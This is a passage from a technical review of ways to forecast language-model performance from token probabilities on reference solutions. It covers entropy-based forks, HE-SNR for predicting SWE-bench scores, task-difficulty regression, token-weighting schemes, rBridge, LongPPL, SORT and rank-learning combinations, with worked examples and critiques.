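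Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the location of the forks. On the same text, about 87% of the positions in the base model's top 20% by entropy were still in the top 20% after 1,360 training steps. The uncertain positions therefore seem fairly stable, which is encouraging for studying a base model before the later stages of training.

In *HTPO*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kinds of high- and low-entropy words in over a million tokens from 500 mathematics questions. They used the same model, Qwen3-8B, so their result doesn't show whether the pattern holds in other models. Connecting words had high entropy in both right and wrong answers. In the examples they inspected, the high-entropy tokens had even higher entropy in wrong answers than in right ones. An answer can therefore go right or wrong at a fork, and the presence of a fork doesn't show that the model will choose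 well.

These experiments measured entropy on the models' own answers, and the training results concern which tokens are useful to learn from, so neither directly shows that entropy on a reference solution predicts success. Patel and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Their search for the best single measure most often selected a form of top-1 accuracy. But when they allowed combinations of three measures, the most frequent choice was average entropy with extra weight on the uncertain positions, which they identify with forking tokens. Entropy seems useful alongside measures of agreement but not as a substitute for them.

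### HE-SNR: measuring agreement only where the model hesitates

*HE-SNR* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines entropy with the reference token's probability to predict how well mid-training checkpoints will later do on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public software repositories. The model acts as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, and hidden tests check its final change. A base model can't do this reliably, so developers normally have to fine-tune a checkpoint before they can tell how promising it was.

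The reference solutions are 500 successful attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench benchmark. They contain about 12.5 million tokens in total, and none is longer than 32,000 tokens. Each turn contains an observation (such as a file or an error message), a thought (the agent's reasoning in words), and an action (such as a command or an edit). The candidate model reads all of this, but only the actions count toward the score.

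The researchers left out the thoughts because these contain many stylistic habits, such as starting a sentence with "Now". They also removed formatting tags, unneeded whitespace, isolated symbols and code comments from the actions. The remaining text is mainly commands, file paths and executable code.

They studied two of Meituan's mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. LongCat-Flash-Lite uses 3 billion of its 68 billion parameters, and LongCat-Flash uses 26 billion of its 560 billion. They fine-tuned each checkpoint for three passes over more than 10,000 software-engineering trajectories, then measured its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

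#### Peaks at two and three options

When a checkpoint ranked the reference token first, its top-10 entropy was usually near zero. When it didn't, the entropies clustered near $\ln 2$ (0.69) and $\ln 3$ (1.10), the values for probability split evenly across two and three tokens. When the reference token was not in the top two, weaker checkpoints had a broad range of entropies around $\ln 4$, while stronger ones had a distinct peak near $\ln 3$.

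In one example from the $\ln 2$ peak, the model gave a single and a double quotation mark a probability of 0.5 each. In one from the $\ln 3$ peak, it gave "print", "expected" and "assert" a third each at the start of a line of test code. The observations, which the metric excludes, also had a peak near $\ln 10$ from digits in text such as line numbers, where every digit from 0 to 9 was equally likely.

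#### The formula

The name HE-SNR stands for high-entropy signal-to-noise ratio. It is

$$\text{HE-SNR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal H}\frac{p(y_t)}{H_{\text{top-}10}(t)}$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the model's original probability for the reference token. The set $\mathcal H$ contains the positions that meet two conditions: the top-10 entropy is above $(\ln 3+\ln 4)/2$, or about 1.24, and the reference token is among the ten most probable. The threshold corresponds to about 3.5 effective options. Higher scores are better.

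For example, suppose the ten most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, and 0.02 for each of the other five. The top-10 entropy is 1.74, so the position counts. If the reference token has a probability of 0.20, the position contributes 0.20/1.74 = 0.115. The contribution would be 0.229 if the reference token were the most probable token and 0.011 if it were one of the five least probable.

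Top-10 entropy can't exceed 2.30, so the denominator is between 1.24 and 2.30. Dividing by it changes the relative contributions of any two positions by less than a factor of two, while the numerator can vary a hundredfold. HE-SNR is therefore mostly the average probability of the reference token at high-entropy positions.

The rule about the top ten is meant to keep differences in style from distorting the average, but it can raise a model's score when its prediction gets worse. If the reference token falls from tenth place to eleventh, the position drops out of the average. Suppose a model has two counted positions, with contributions of 0.229 and 0.011, so its score is 0.120. If the second reference token becomes slightly less probable and leaves the top ten, the score rises to 0.229. This may be rare overall, since more than 99.6% of the reference tokens were in the top ten, but it is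 probably more common at the uncertain positions that the metric uses.

#### How well it ordered the checkpoints

Wang, Fu and colleagues report two correlations between HE-SNR and the later benchmark scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. If there are no ties, Kendall correlation is the share of checkpoint pairs that HE-SNR puts in the same order as the benchmark scores, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

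| Tokens scored | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| All thinking tokens | 0.558 | 0.519 |
| All action tokens | 0.967 | 0.944 |
| Actions without formatting tags | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Also without extra whitespace and symbols | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| Also without code comments | 0.965 | 0.979 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from scoring actions instead of thoughts. Cleaning up the actions barely changed the Pearson correlation and slightly raised the Kendall correlation.

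The five Kendall values are consistent with a set of 19 checkpoints in which three pairs tied on the benchmark. If so, ranking by the thinking tokens puts 40 of the other 168 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4 for all action tokens and 1 for the cleaned actions. The evidence for cleaning the actions is then a difference of three pairs, which is much weaker than the evidence for ignoring the thinking tokens.

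### The long-context tax

The main reason to prefer HE-SNR to perplexity comes from Meituan's extension of the models' context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. These models represent a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors, and the extension changes the speed of the rotations. Until the network adjusts, its attention to earlier text is less precise and its predictions are less sharp. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this temporary loss the "long-context tax".

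The tax was negligible in the smaller model but large in the bigger one. After 200 steps of the extension, the bigger model's perplexity and top-1 accuracy on the filtered actions were clearly worse than before, but its top-10 accuracy was stable and its success on SWE-bench after fine-tuning had gone up. A developer watching only perplexity would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

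For example, if the reference token's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80 at every position, perplexity would rise from 1.05 to 1.25, but the token would still rank first everywhere. In the real model, some reference tokens did lose first place, but most of those stayed among the top candidates. Fine-tuning then moved them back up, and the difference in top-1 accuracy almost disappeared.

HE-SNR kept rising through the extension. The number of positions above the entropy threshold jumped at step 200, but the metric is an average over those positions, so having more of them does not automatically lower it. The researchers also tried perplexity restricted to the same positions. With filtered actions, it followed the benchmark much better than ordinary perplexity did, but the tax still affected it.

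This result is a useful warning about perplexity, but it is narrower evidence for HE-SNR because the effect was large in only one model, during one change to its training. It doesn't show that HE-SNR would remain reliable after other changes, such as a new tokenizer or a different mix of training data.

### How much the HE-SNR results prove

Nineteen checkpoints is a small sample, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. Later checkpoints usually perform better, so any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate with success. Combining two models of very different sizes can raise the correlation further. If the larger model usually scores higher on the benchmark, a metric that only distinguishes the two models already ranks about half of the checkpoint pairs correctly. A harder test would compare checkpoints at the same stage of training that differ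 only in their data.

All the checkpoints with benchmark scores come from Meituan, and the researchers disclose that they are employees or interns there. Few outside researchers could fine-tune and test so many checkpoints of a 560-billion-parameter model, but other groups would need to repeat the study on their own models before relying on the metric.

The reference solutions are also unusually close to the target, because they solve tasks from the benchmark being forecast and the researchers produced them by the same method as the fine-tuning data. This is legitimate for predicting that benchmark after that kind of fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether the scores would predict success on new repositories, or if they were computed on solutions that people wrote in a different style.

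The researchers chose the threshold after looking at the entropies of the same models. They also tried other values between $\ln 2$ and $\ln 5$, and the correlations were nearly as high for values near the chosen one. The result therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold, but they tested every threshold on the same checkpoints they had used to choose the original.

#### The entropy compression hypothesis

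Wang, Fu and colleagues explain the peaks with their entropy compression hypothesis, under which training drives a model toward spreading probability evenly over a small number of tokens. They call this state "reasonable hesitation" and argue that, in logical domains, a model that can maintain it over more tokens has more advanced reasoning.

The hypothesis that more advanced reasoning comes with more options is hard to falsify. In stronger checkpoints, the number of options fell from about four to three, which the researchers describe as progress through compression. They also discount the peak at ten options because it came from unpredictable digits. Both explanations may be reasonable, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results.

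A simpler possible explanation for the peaks is that entropy changes very little near an even split. A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 0.693 ($\ln 2$), and a 60–40 choice has 0.673. All splits from 50–50 to about 66–34 fall within 0.05 of $\ln 2$. If a model's two-way choices were spread evenly from 50–50 to complete certainty, about 32% would fall into the top 7% of the entropy range, so a peak would appear at $\ln 2$ even if the model had no tendency toward even splits. The entropies of three-way choices cluster near $\ln 3$ for the same reason, and restricting the sample to reference tokens ranked third or lower makes such choices more common.

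This doesn't explain why stronger checkpoints moved from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 3$, which could be a real sign of progress. Similar peaks appeared in Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, two models from other companies, and on 5,000 mathematics questions. But peaks in other models don't show that HE-SNR predicts those models' success.

The researchers' own examples also raise doubts about whether the peaks represent reasoning. Five of the ten examples for $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$ are digits, including one that sets how many search results to display. Another example is the choice of quotation mark, where both options work. They acknowledge the general problem and suggest rewriting code into a standard style so that high entropy would reflect logical uncertainty more often.

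#### Fine-tuning lowers the score

Supervised fine-tuning improved perplexity over the whole text but lowered HE-SNR. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model a style but somewhat weakens its reasoning at difficult points.

It could also result from a change in which positions are averaged. Suppose a base model is unsure at two positions, which contribute 0.31 and 0.06, for an average of 0.185. Fine-tuning makes it confident and correct at the first position and changes nothing at the second. The first position then falls below the entropy threshold and is excluded, so the score drops to 0.06 even though the model has improved. Perplexity restricted to the uncertain positions also got worse after fine-tuning, but it uses the same changing set, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Scoring both versions of the model on a fixed list of positions would show whether the changing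 set is the cause.

HE-SNR can't be used to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, because the fine-tuned version scores lower even though it can carry out SWE-bench tasks and the base model mostly can't. The metric is meant for comparing base checkpoints that will all go through the same fine-tuning.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Entropy is much worse at predicting which tasks will be hard. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. The tasks include programming, mathematics, cybersecurity, web navigation and office work. The results come from 497 agents, each a model combined with the software through which it acts.

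To turn successes and failures into a difficulty for each task, they used a standard model from educational testing. It gives agent $a$ an ability $\theta_a$ and task $t$ a difficulty $\beta_t$, and assumes

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\beta_t)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Estimating agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties together makes tasks comparable even when different agents attempted them. The estimated difficulty also reflects other reasons for failure, such as a broken grader or unclear instructions.

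Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reasoning trace of up to 4,000 tokens for each task, based on a description of the task and its environment. Krsteski and Meyer ran Qwen3-8B-Base on each trace and recorded the entropy of its predictions over the 100 most probable tokens at each position. The traces resemble reference solutions, but nobody had checked that they were correct or that following them would complete the tasks.

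They summarized each trace's entropies and used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict difficulty from these summaries. They tested the regression on new tasks from the benchmarks used in training and, more strictly, on a benchmark left out of training. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty within each benchmark's own scale.

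| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical summary of the trace's meaning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy predicted difficulty better than any other single kind of information, but still weakly. If difficulty and the predictions both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.193 would mean ordering about 56% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On an unseen benchmark, entropy predicted difficulty only slightly better than the length of the description did.

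The full feature set included entropies from five models, the differences between them, facts about the benchmark and the structure of the task description. It did considerably better on familiar benchmarks but lost much of that advantage on unseen ones. Other regression methods didn't close the gap. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.475 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.130 on unseen ones.

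Predictions on familiar benchmarks improved when average entropy was supplemented with measures of its spread, its slope and its values near the beginning and end of the trace. This makes sense because a model usually becomes less uncertain as it reads more context, so a surprising condition late in a trace may have lower entropy than an ordinary opening sentence and still be what makes the task hard.

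Even a weak prediction can be useful if it takes far fewer tokens than running the agents. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running agents on 100 tasks ten times each would take about 100 million tokens, while producing and reading the traces would take about 4 million. A benchmark designer could use such predictions to decide which tasks to try first, but could hardly rely on them to decide which tasks are too easy to keep.

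Comparing the predictions with agents' actual results can also help identify unusual tasks. An audit by OpenAI found that one SWE-bench Verified task omitted necessary information from its description. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, and it was much harder than predicted. The audit also discussed a task as an example of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answer in training. That task was easier than predicted. These are only two cases, so they don't show how often the comparison works.

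#### Why AUC makes poor predictions look good

Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUC, a common measure of predictive quality, is misleading here. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failed one, where the score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty can't rank tasks, but it still had an AUC of 0.715 because the score includes the agent's ability, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this still couldn't distinguish between tasks from the same benchmark. The fitted difficulties themselves reached only 0.937.

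This second predictor also had a Spearman correlation of 0.519 with the raw difficulties, simply because some benchmarks are harder than others. Krsteski and Meyer therefore rescaled difficulties within each benchmark before computing the correlations in the table, which would otherwise have looked much stronger.

### Why checkpoints are easier to order than tasks

The HE-SNR and task-difficulty correlations are of different types, so their exact values aren't comparable, but the gap between them is too large for that to explain. The most important difference is that the HE-SNR correlations compare checkpoints on the same 500 trajectories, while the task-difficulty correlations compare tasks that each have their own trace.

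Suppose greater difficulty adds 0.05 to the average entropy of a trace, while differences in vocabulary, formatting and subject typically change it by 0.30. Those differences can easily hide the effect of difficulty when we compare two tasks. But a consistent difference of 0.05 between two checkpoints on the same text would be easy to detect, especially over millions of tokens.

HE-SNR also uses more information than entropy alone. It uses entropy to select positions, then measures how much probability the model gave to a token from a successful solution. Krsteski and Meyer's entropy features don't take into account whether the model would have chosen the next token in the trace, which may itself be part of a mistake. These features can therefore make a hard task look easy when the model is confidently wrong about it.

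The forecasts also have different targets. HE-SNR uses a checkpoint's predictions to forecast that checkpoint's success after fine-tuning. The task study uses the uncertainty of one 8-billion-parameter model to forecast how hundreds of other agents will do, many of which use tools or are much more capable. Those agents may easily handle what the small model is uncertain about, and they may fail for reasons that don't appear in the trace, such as a website that doesn't load.

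Comparing several models' entropies on the same trace can reduce the effect of the text. Krsteski and Meyer included these differences among their features. Adding more models improved the predictions on familiar benchmarks, but not consistently on unseen ones.

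## Which tokens count: weighting, filtering and combining

Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict. Almost any model can finish a word, close a bracket or copy a variable name from the line above. These tokens far outnumber the ones that express the choice of method, but a plain average gives every token the same weight. Patel and colleagues point out that punctuation and function words, which most models predict well, obscure the signal.

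Suppose a solution has 900 common tokens and 100 rare ones, such as technical terms and key numbers. Model A ranks the reference token first for 99% of the common tokens and 40% of the rare ones. Model B does so for 96% of the common tokens and 60% of the rare ones. Overall, A's top-1 accuracy is 93.1% and B's is 92.4%, because A's 3-point lead on the common tokens outweighs its 20-point deficit on the rare ones. If the rare tokens decide whether the solution works, this average ranks the models in the wrong order.

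HE-SNR discards every position where the model's entropy is low. Patel and colleagues keep every position they score but weight some more heavily than others.

### A library of 80 proxy metrics

Each of their proxy metrics combines a statistic $m_t$, such as the rank of the reference token at position $t$, with a weight $w_t$. For one solution, its value is

$$\Phi = s\,\frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

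where $s$ is either +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher value indicates a better model. Cross-entropy, for example, gets −1. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, doubling every weight changes nothing.

The score for a task is the mean of $\Phi$ over all its problems, so a problem with a short solution counts as much as one with a long solution. If several experts wrote solutions, the score is also averaged over them.

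The library has ten statistics: cross-entropy, entropy, rank, reciprocal rank, margin, wrong-confidence, and top-k accuracy for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5. Combining each with eight weightings gives 80 metrics, all from the same forward pass.

| Weighting | Weight at one position | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1$ | Nothing in particular |
| Probability | $p(y_t)$ | Reference tokens the model expected |
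| Disagreement | $1-p(y_t)$ | Reference tokens the model did not expect |
| Entropy | $H_t$ | Positions where the model is unsure |
| Inverse entropy | $1-H_t$ | Positions where the model is sure |
| Frequency | $\text{freq}(y_t)$ | Common tokens |
| Inverse frequency | $1-\text{freq}(y_t)$ | Rare tokens |
| Gaussian | $e^{-(L_t-\bar L)^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Tokens whose loss is typical of the solution |

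Here $H_t$ is entropy scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\text{freq}(y_t)$ is how often the token $y_t$ occurs in the collection of problems and solutions. $L_t$ is the cross-entropy at position $t$, and $\bar L$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the solution.

Some of these weightings differ much more from uniform weighting than their opposites do. Entropy is close to zero at most positions, so weighting by it gives most of the solution almost no weight. Inverse entropy is close to 1 at the same positions, so weighting by it is almost the same as uniform weighting.

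The Gaussian weighting mainly filters out outliers. Suppose the mean loss is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of zero and a weight of 0.92. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and a weight of 0.003. This keeps typos and odd symbols from distorting the average, but it also nearly removes any crucial step to which the model gave a very low probability.

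The sign $s$ is obvious for most of the statistics but not for entropy. The paper gives only the general rule, with cross-entropy as its example, and doesn't specify whether high or low entropy counts as better. With a single metric, the wrong sign reverses the ranking. A fitted combination can correct the sign with a negative coefficient, but readers then need to know which sign the software used to interpret the coefficient on entropy.

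### When rare-token weighting changes the order

Suppose each common token in the example makes up 5% of the collection and each rare token 0.01%. The table gives both models' top-1 accuracy under uniform weighting, inverse frequency as Patel and colleagues define it, and a stronger alternative, the negative logarithm of frequency.

| Weighting | Weight of a common token | Weight of a rare token | Model A | Model B |
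|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| 1 − frequency | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| −ln(frequency) | 3.0 | 9.2 | 84.0% | 86.9% |

The logarithmic weighting reverses the order because a rare token counts about three times as much as a common one. The library's weighting keeps A ahead and can reverse only a near tie. For example, if B's accuracy on common tokens were 96.7%, A would lead by 0.07 percentage points with uniform weights, and B would lead by 0.03 with inverse-frequency weights.

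If "frequency" means a token's share of all the tokens, the weight $1-\text{freq}$ is near 1 for almost every token in any real collection, and "inverse-frequency-weighted top-1 accuracy" is nearly the same number as plain top-1 accuracy. Patel and colleagues' search for a single metric selected this one most often, and they attribute its success to its focus on rare tokens. That explanation would be more convincing if the weighting clearly separated rare tokens from common ones.

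Weighting by frequency itself is much more selective. In the example, a common token gets 500 times the weight of a rare one, so the metric measures almost only agreement on common tokens. It may nonetheless suit very small models, which still differ in how well they predict ordinary text.

### Weights that depend on the candidate

Uniform and frequency-based weights are the same for every model that splits the text into the same tokens. The other five weightings come from the candidate's own predictions, so each model's average emphasizes different positions. As with HE-SNR, a model can then improve and get a worse score. Here is an example with a solution of two tokens:

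| | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Cross-entropy, uniform | Cross-entropy, disagreement-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Model D | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 2.28 |

Model D predicts one token better than Model C and the other equally well, but its weighted cross-entropy is higher. The first token's weight drops from 0.50 for Model C to 0.01 for Model D, so Model D's average consists almost entirely of the token it still gets wrong, while Model C's also includes a moderately easy token.

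Probability weighting has the opposite fault. It gives little weight to reference tokens to which the model assigned low probability, so the model's worst errors hardly affect its score.

One solution is to compute the weights once, from a single fixed model, and apply them to every candidate model. This takes one more forward pass per solution and makes the averages comparable. Patel and colleagues instead rely on testing, since a metric that ranks models badly on tasks with known scores won't be selected. This is reasonable if the new candidates resemble the models used to select the metric, but less reliable for a candidate with unusual confidence, whose weights may fall on quite different tokens.

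### Which part of the solution to score

Patel and colleagues compute their metrics on only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better in their experiments than using all the tokens. The earlier tokens still serve as context.

They don't explain why the end works better. The solutions in their main experiment came from reasoning models, which often try several approaches before settling on one, so the last 1,000 tokens may contain a cleaner version of the argument. Those tokens may also repeat earlier results, in which case part of the score measures whether the candidate can copy from its context. The best cutoff therefore likely depends on who wrote the solutions. Many human solutions are shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the cutoff would have no effect on them.

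They also keep solutions with wrong answers, to imitate a setting where the expert is imperfect and nobody can check the work. A wrong solution may still contain many correct steps, but agreeing with the mistaken steps also improves a model's score.

### rBridge: weighting by a stronger model's confidence

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduces rBridge, a method that uses small models, with at most a billion parameters, to forecast how well large models will reason. GPT-4o solves each problem, and rBridge measures the small model's loss on each token of GPT-4o's reasoning, excluding the final answer. It weights each token's loss by multiplying it by the probability GPT-4o gave that token.

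The two models may split the text into tokens differently, so rBridge computes the weights letter by letter. If GPT-4o wrote "unhappy" as "un" with a probability of 0.5 and "happy" with a probability of 1, two letters get 0.5 and five get 1. If "unhappy" is a single token for the small model, that token's weight is the average over the seven letters, 0.86.

The weights within each solution are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, confidences of 0.60, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00 become 0, 0.75, 0.95 and 1. The score is the mean of the weighted losses, not divided by the sum of the weights, so a solution with mostly low weights contributes less to the total.

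Koh and colleagues hypothesize that the stronger model's confidence indicates which tokens matter for the task. In their example, a step such as "sum modulo 9" is crucial, while line breaks and numbering are not. This is plausible, since a strong model should be less certain about arbitrary wording than about a calculation with only one correct result. But it is also nearly certain about word endings and closing brackets, so these keep almost their full weight. The token it is least certain about gets a weight of exactly zero, even if that token determines the solution's method. In the reasoning that Wang, Yu and colleagues studied, the uncertain positions were often the ones where the reasoning could continue in different ways.

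The weights also contributed little in the main experiment. Koh and colleagues fitted a curve predicting the benchmark score of a model with 13 billion parameters from the loss of a model with 1 billion, at matching points in training. The table gives the average $R^2$ over six benchmarks, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for.

| Text the small model reads | Average $R^2$ |
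|---|---|
| The benchmark's own answers | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning, unweighted | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning, weighted | 0.874 |

Almost all of the improvement came from changing the text. The weights raised $R^2$ from 0.864 to 0.890 on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, made no visible difference on two other benchmarks, and slightly lowered $R^2$ on HumanEval. They helped more when the larger model went through supervised fine-tuning before its test, where the average $R^2$ was 0.846 with the weights and 0.820 without them.

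The wording of a solution matters partly because a small base model predicts poorly when the text looks unlike its training data. Replacing the benchmarks' answers with GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the average loss by 74.7%. Koh and colleagues also criticize an earlier method whose solutions included phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which rarely appear in pretraining text. Removing such phrases is a simple filter that needs no weights. In Koh and colleagues' preliminary tests, removing solutions with wrong answers brought minimal improvement.

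The main practical limitation of rBridge is that it needs the writer's token probabilities, whereas the metrics of Patel and colleagues need only the text. Some companies provide these probabilities for their closed models and others don't, and a human writer can't provide them. An open-weight model could compute probabilities for a human solution, but they would measure how predictable the solution is to that model, not how sure the human was of each step.

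### LongPPL: tokens that depend on distant context

Ordinary perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model uses long documents. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang et al., 2024) attributes this to averaging over all tokens, which obscures how well the model predicts the few that require long context. The paper's metric, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on those tokens.

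To find these tokens, a fixed selector model processes the text twice, once with the full context and once with only a window of recent text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes a version that selects a token if its loss is below 2 with the full context and more than 2 higher with the window. Equivalently, the token's probability must be above 0.135 with the full context and less than about a seventh of its full-context value with the window.

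For example, a report might name an official near the beginning and repeat the name 20,000 tokens later. If the selector gives the repeated name a probability of 0.6 given all the preceding text, but only 0.01 given the last 4,096 tokens, the name counts. Requiring a high probability given the full text excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with that context, such as a new name.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* found that only 1.42% of tokens qualified in 10,000 government reports cut to at most 32,768 tokens. The average was 466 per report, but one report had just 6. Scores from so few tokens are unreliable. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their LongPPL was occasionally extremely large. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) avoids the problem by pooling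 all selected tokens, 3,920 from 49 reports, before computing perplexity. It also uses the same selected tokens for every model it compares, so a candidate's own confidence doesn't affect which positions count.

Patel and colleagues cite a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and results on long-context benchmarks, where ordinary perplexity showed almost no correlation. But the filter doesn't help with every kind of text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried LongPPL as a measure of different styles of step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma-3 4B, LongPPL's Spearman correlations were 0.60 and 0.62 with windows of 64 and 256 tokens, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The paper suggests that the reasoning was too short for distant context to matter. LongPPL seems better suited to solutions like those of software agents, where a command may depend on a file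 the agent opened many turns earlier.

### SORT: tokens that depend on a plan

*Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SORT, a training method that identifies the tokens that become predictable once the model is shown how the solution works. The same way of scoring tokens could also be used for evaluation.

It addresses a weakness of a common type of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the model has no better attempt to learn from. A reference solution could help, but training on all of it equally would put much of the effort into routine algebra and wording.

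SORT first has the model extract a plan from the reference solution. The model then reads the solution twice, once after only the problem and once after the problem and the plan. The salience of a token is

$$\hat\sigma_t = \log p_{\text{plan}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t)$$

A large positive value means the plan made the token much easier to predict. The token's training weight is the geometric mean of the two probabilities, $\sqrt{p_{\text{base}}\,p_{\text{plan}}}$. The table shows three made-up tokens.

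| Token | Without plan | With plan | Salience | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine algebra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Choice of method | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar notation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

SORT is meant to find the choice of method, a step that is hard for the model but that it can manage. The unfamiliar notation stays improbable even with the plan, so it has little influence.

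Giving routine algebra the highest weight does little harm in training, because a token that already has a probability of 0.98 leaves almost nothing to learn. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the weight times $1-p_{\text{base}}$, which is about 0.02 for the algebra and 0.10 for the choice of method. An evaluation metric has no such factor, so with the training weights the algebra would count ten times as much as the choice of method in an average of top-1 accuracy. An evaluator should weight tokens by their salience instead.

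Such a metric would also score intermediate results as important reasoning steps if the plan included them, because the model could easily copy those numbers. A weak model may also extract a poor plan, and the paper's theoretical guarantee weakens as the extracted plan departs from the true one. If one strong model wrote the plans and computed the salience, every candidate would have the same plans and weights. But the weights would then emphasize the steps that are difficult for the strong model, which may not be the ones that separate the candidates.

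### Turning 80 numbers into a ranking

Patel and colleagues try four ways of combining 80 metrics into a single score, since the metrics often rank models differently. All four require benchmark scores for some models on some tasks to determine which metrics are reliable.

The simplest method uses only the metric with the highest average Spearman correlation on the tasks with known scores. It is easy to interpret but ignores the other 79 metrics.

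The score is a weighted sum of three metrics, $\alpha_1\Phi_1+\alpha_2\Phi_2+\alpha_3\Phi_3$. The search covers all 82,160 ways to choose three metrics from 80, with many combinations of coefficients for each. Only the ratios of the coefficients matter, because multiplying all three by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. These ratios range from −1,000 to 1,000.

Negative coefficients can be useful. For instance, subtracting frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy lowers the score of a model that agrees with the reference mostly on common tokens. But with so many formulas and only 18 models, some formulas will fit the known scores by luck, so a good fit means little until the researchers test the formula on other tasks.

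**Linear RankSVM.** This method gives each of the 80 metrics a coefficient and learns the coefficients from pairs of models. If model $a$ has a higher benchmark score than model $b$, its combined score $\mathbf w\cdot\Phi_a$ should exceed $\mathbf w\cdot\Phi_b$ by at least 1. The pairwise hinge loss penalizes any shortfall:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-\mathbf w\cdot(\Phi_a-\Phi_b)\bigr)$$

If $a$ leads by 1.5, the loss is zero. If it leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and if it trails by 0.5, the loss is 1.5. Training minimizes the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes it less likely that a metric gets a large coefficient just because it happened to fit a few pairs.

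Learning from pairs suits this problem because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A score of 40% may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, but the order of two models is meaningful on either. Eleven models with no ties give 55 pairs per task, but because the pairs share models, they contain much less information than 55 independent comparisons.

**RBF RankSVM.** A linear score gives each metric the same effect whatever the values of the others. That can't express a rule such as "low entropy is good if the model agrees with the reference and bad if it doesn't". The RBF version can, because it scores a model by its similarity to the models it was trained on:

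$$f(\Phi)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert\Phi-\Phi_i\rVert^2}$$

Each $\Phi_i$ is the set of metrics for one training example, $\alpha_i$ is a learned coefficient, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The metrics need comparable scales because mean rank can be in the hundreds while accuracy never exceeds 1. Without rescaling, the distance would mostly measure differences in rank.

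The extra flexibility makes the method less dependable for unusual models. With $\gamma = 1$, a training example at a distance of 3 contributes only about 0.0001 of its coefficient, so a candidate far from every training example gets a score near zero, whether it is much better or much worse than all of them. A linear score keeps rising as the metrics improve, which helps when the new model is stronger than any in the training set. The two versions tied on average in the tests by Patel and colleagues, so there is little reason to prefer the more complicated one.

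## Why matching tokens is not the same as solving the task

Two models can predict the tokens of a reference solution equally well and still differ widely in how often they solve the task. Patel and colleagues treat close agreement with the reference as a sign that a model has learned how to solve the task, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

### The chance of writing the reference exactly

If a model samples from its unmodified distribution, the probability that it writes a particular solution is the product of the probabilities of that solution's tokens. For a reference solution of $T$ tokens, counting the marker that ends the answer,

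$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = e^{-TL}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. If the reference is correct, the model's chance of success on one attempt is at least this high, because writing the reference is one way to succeed.

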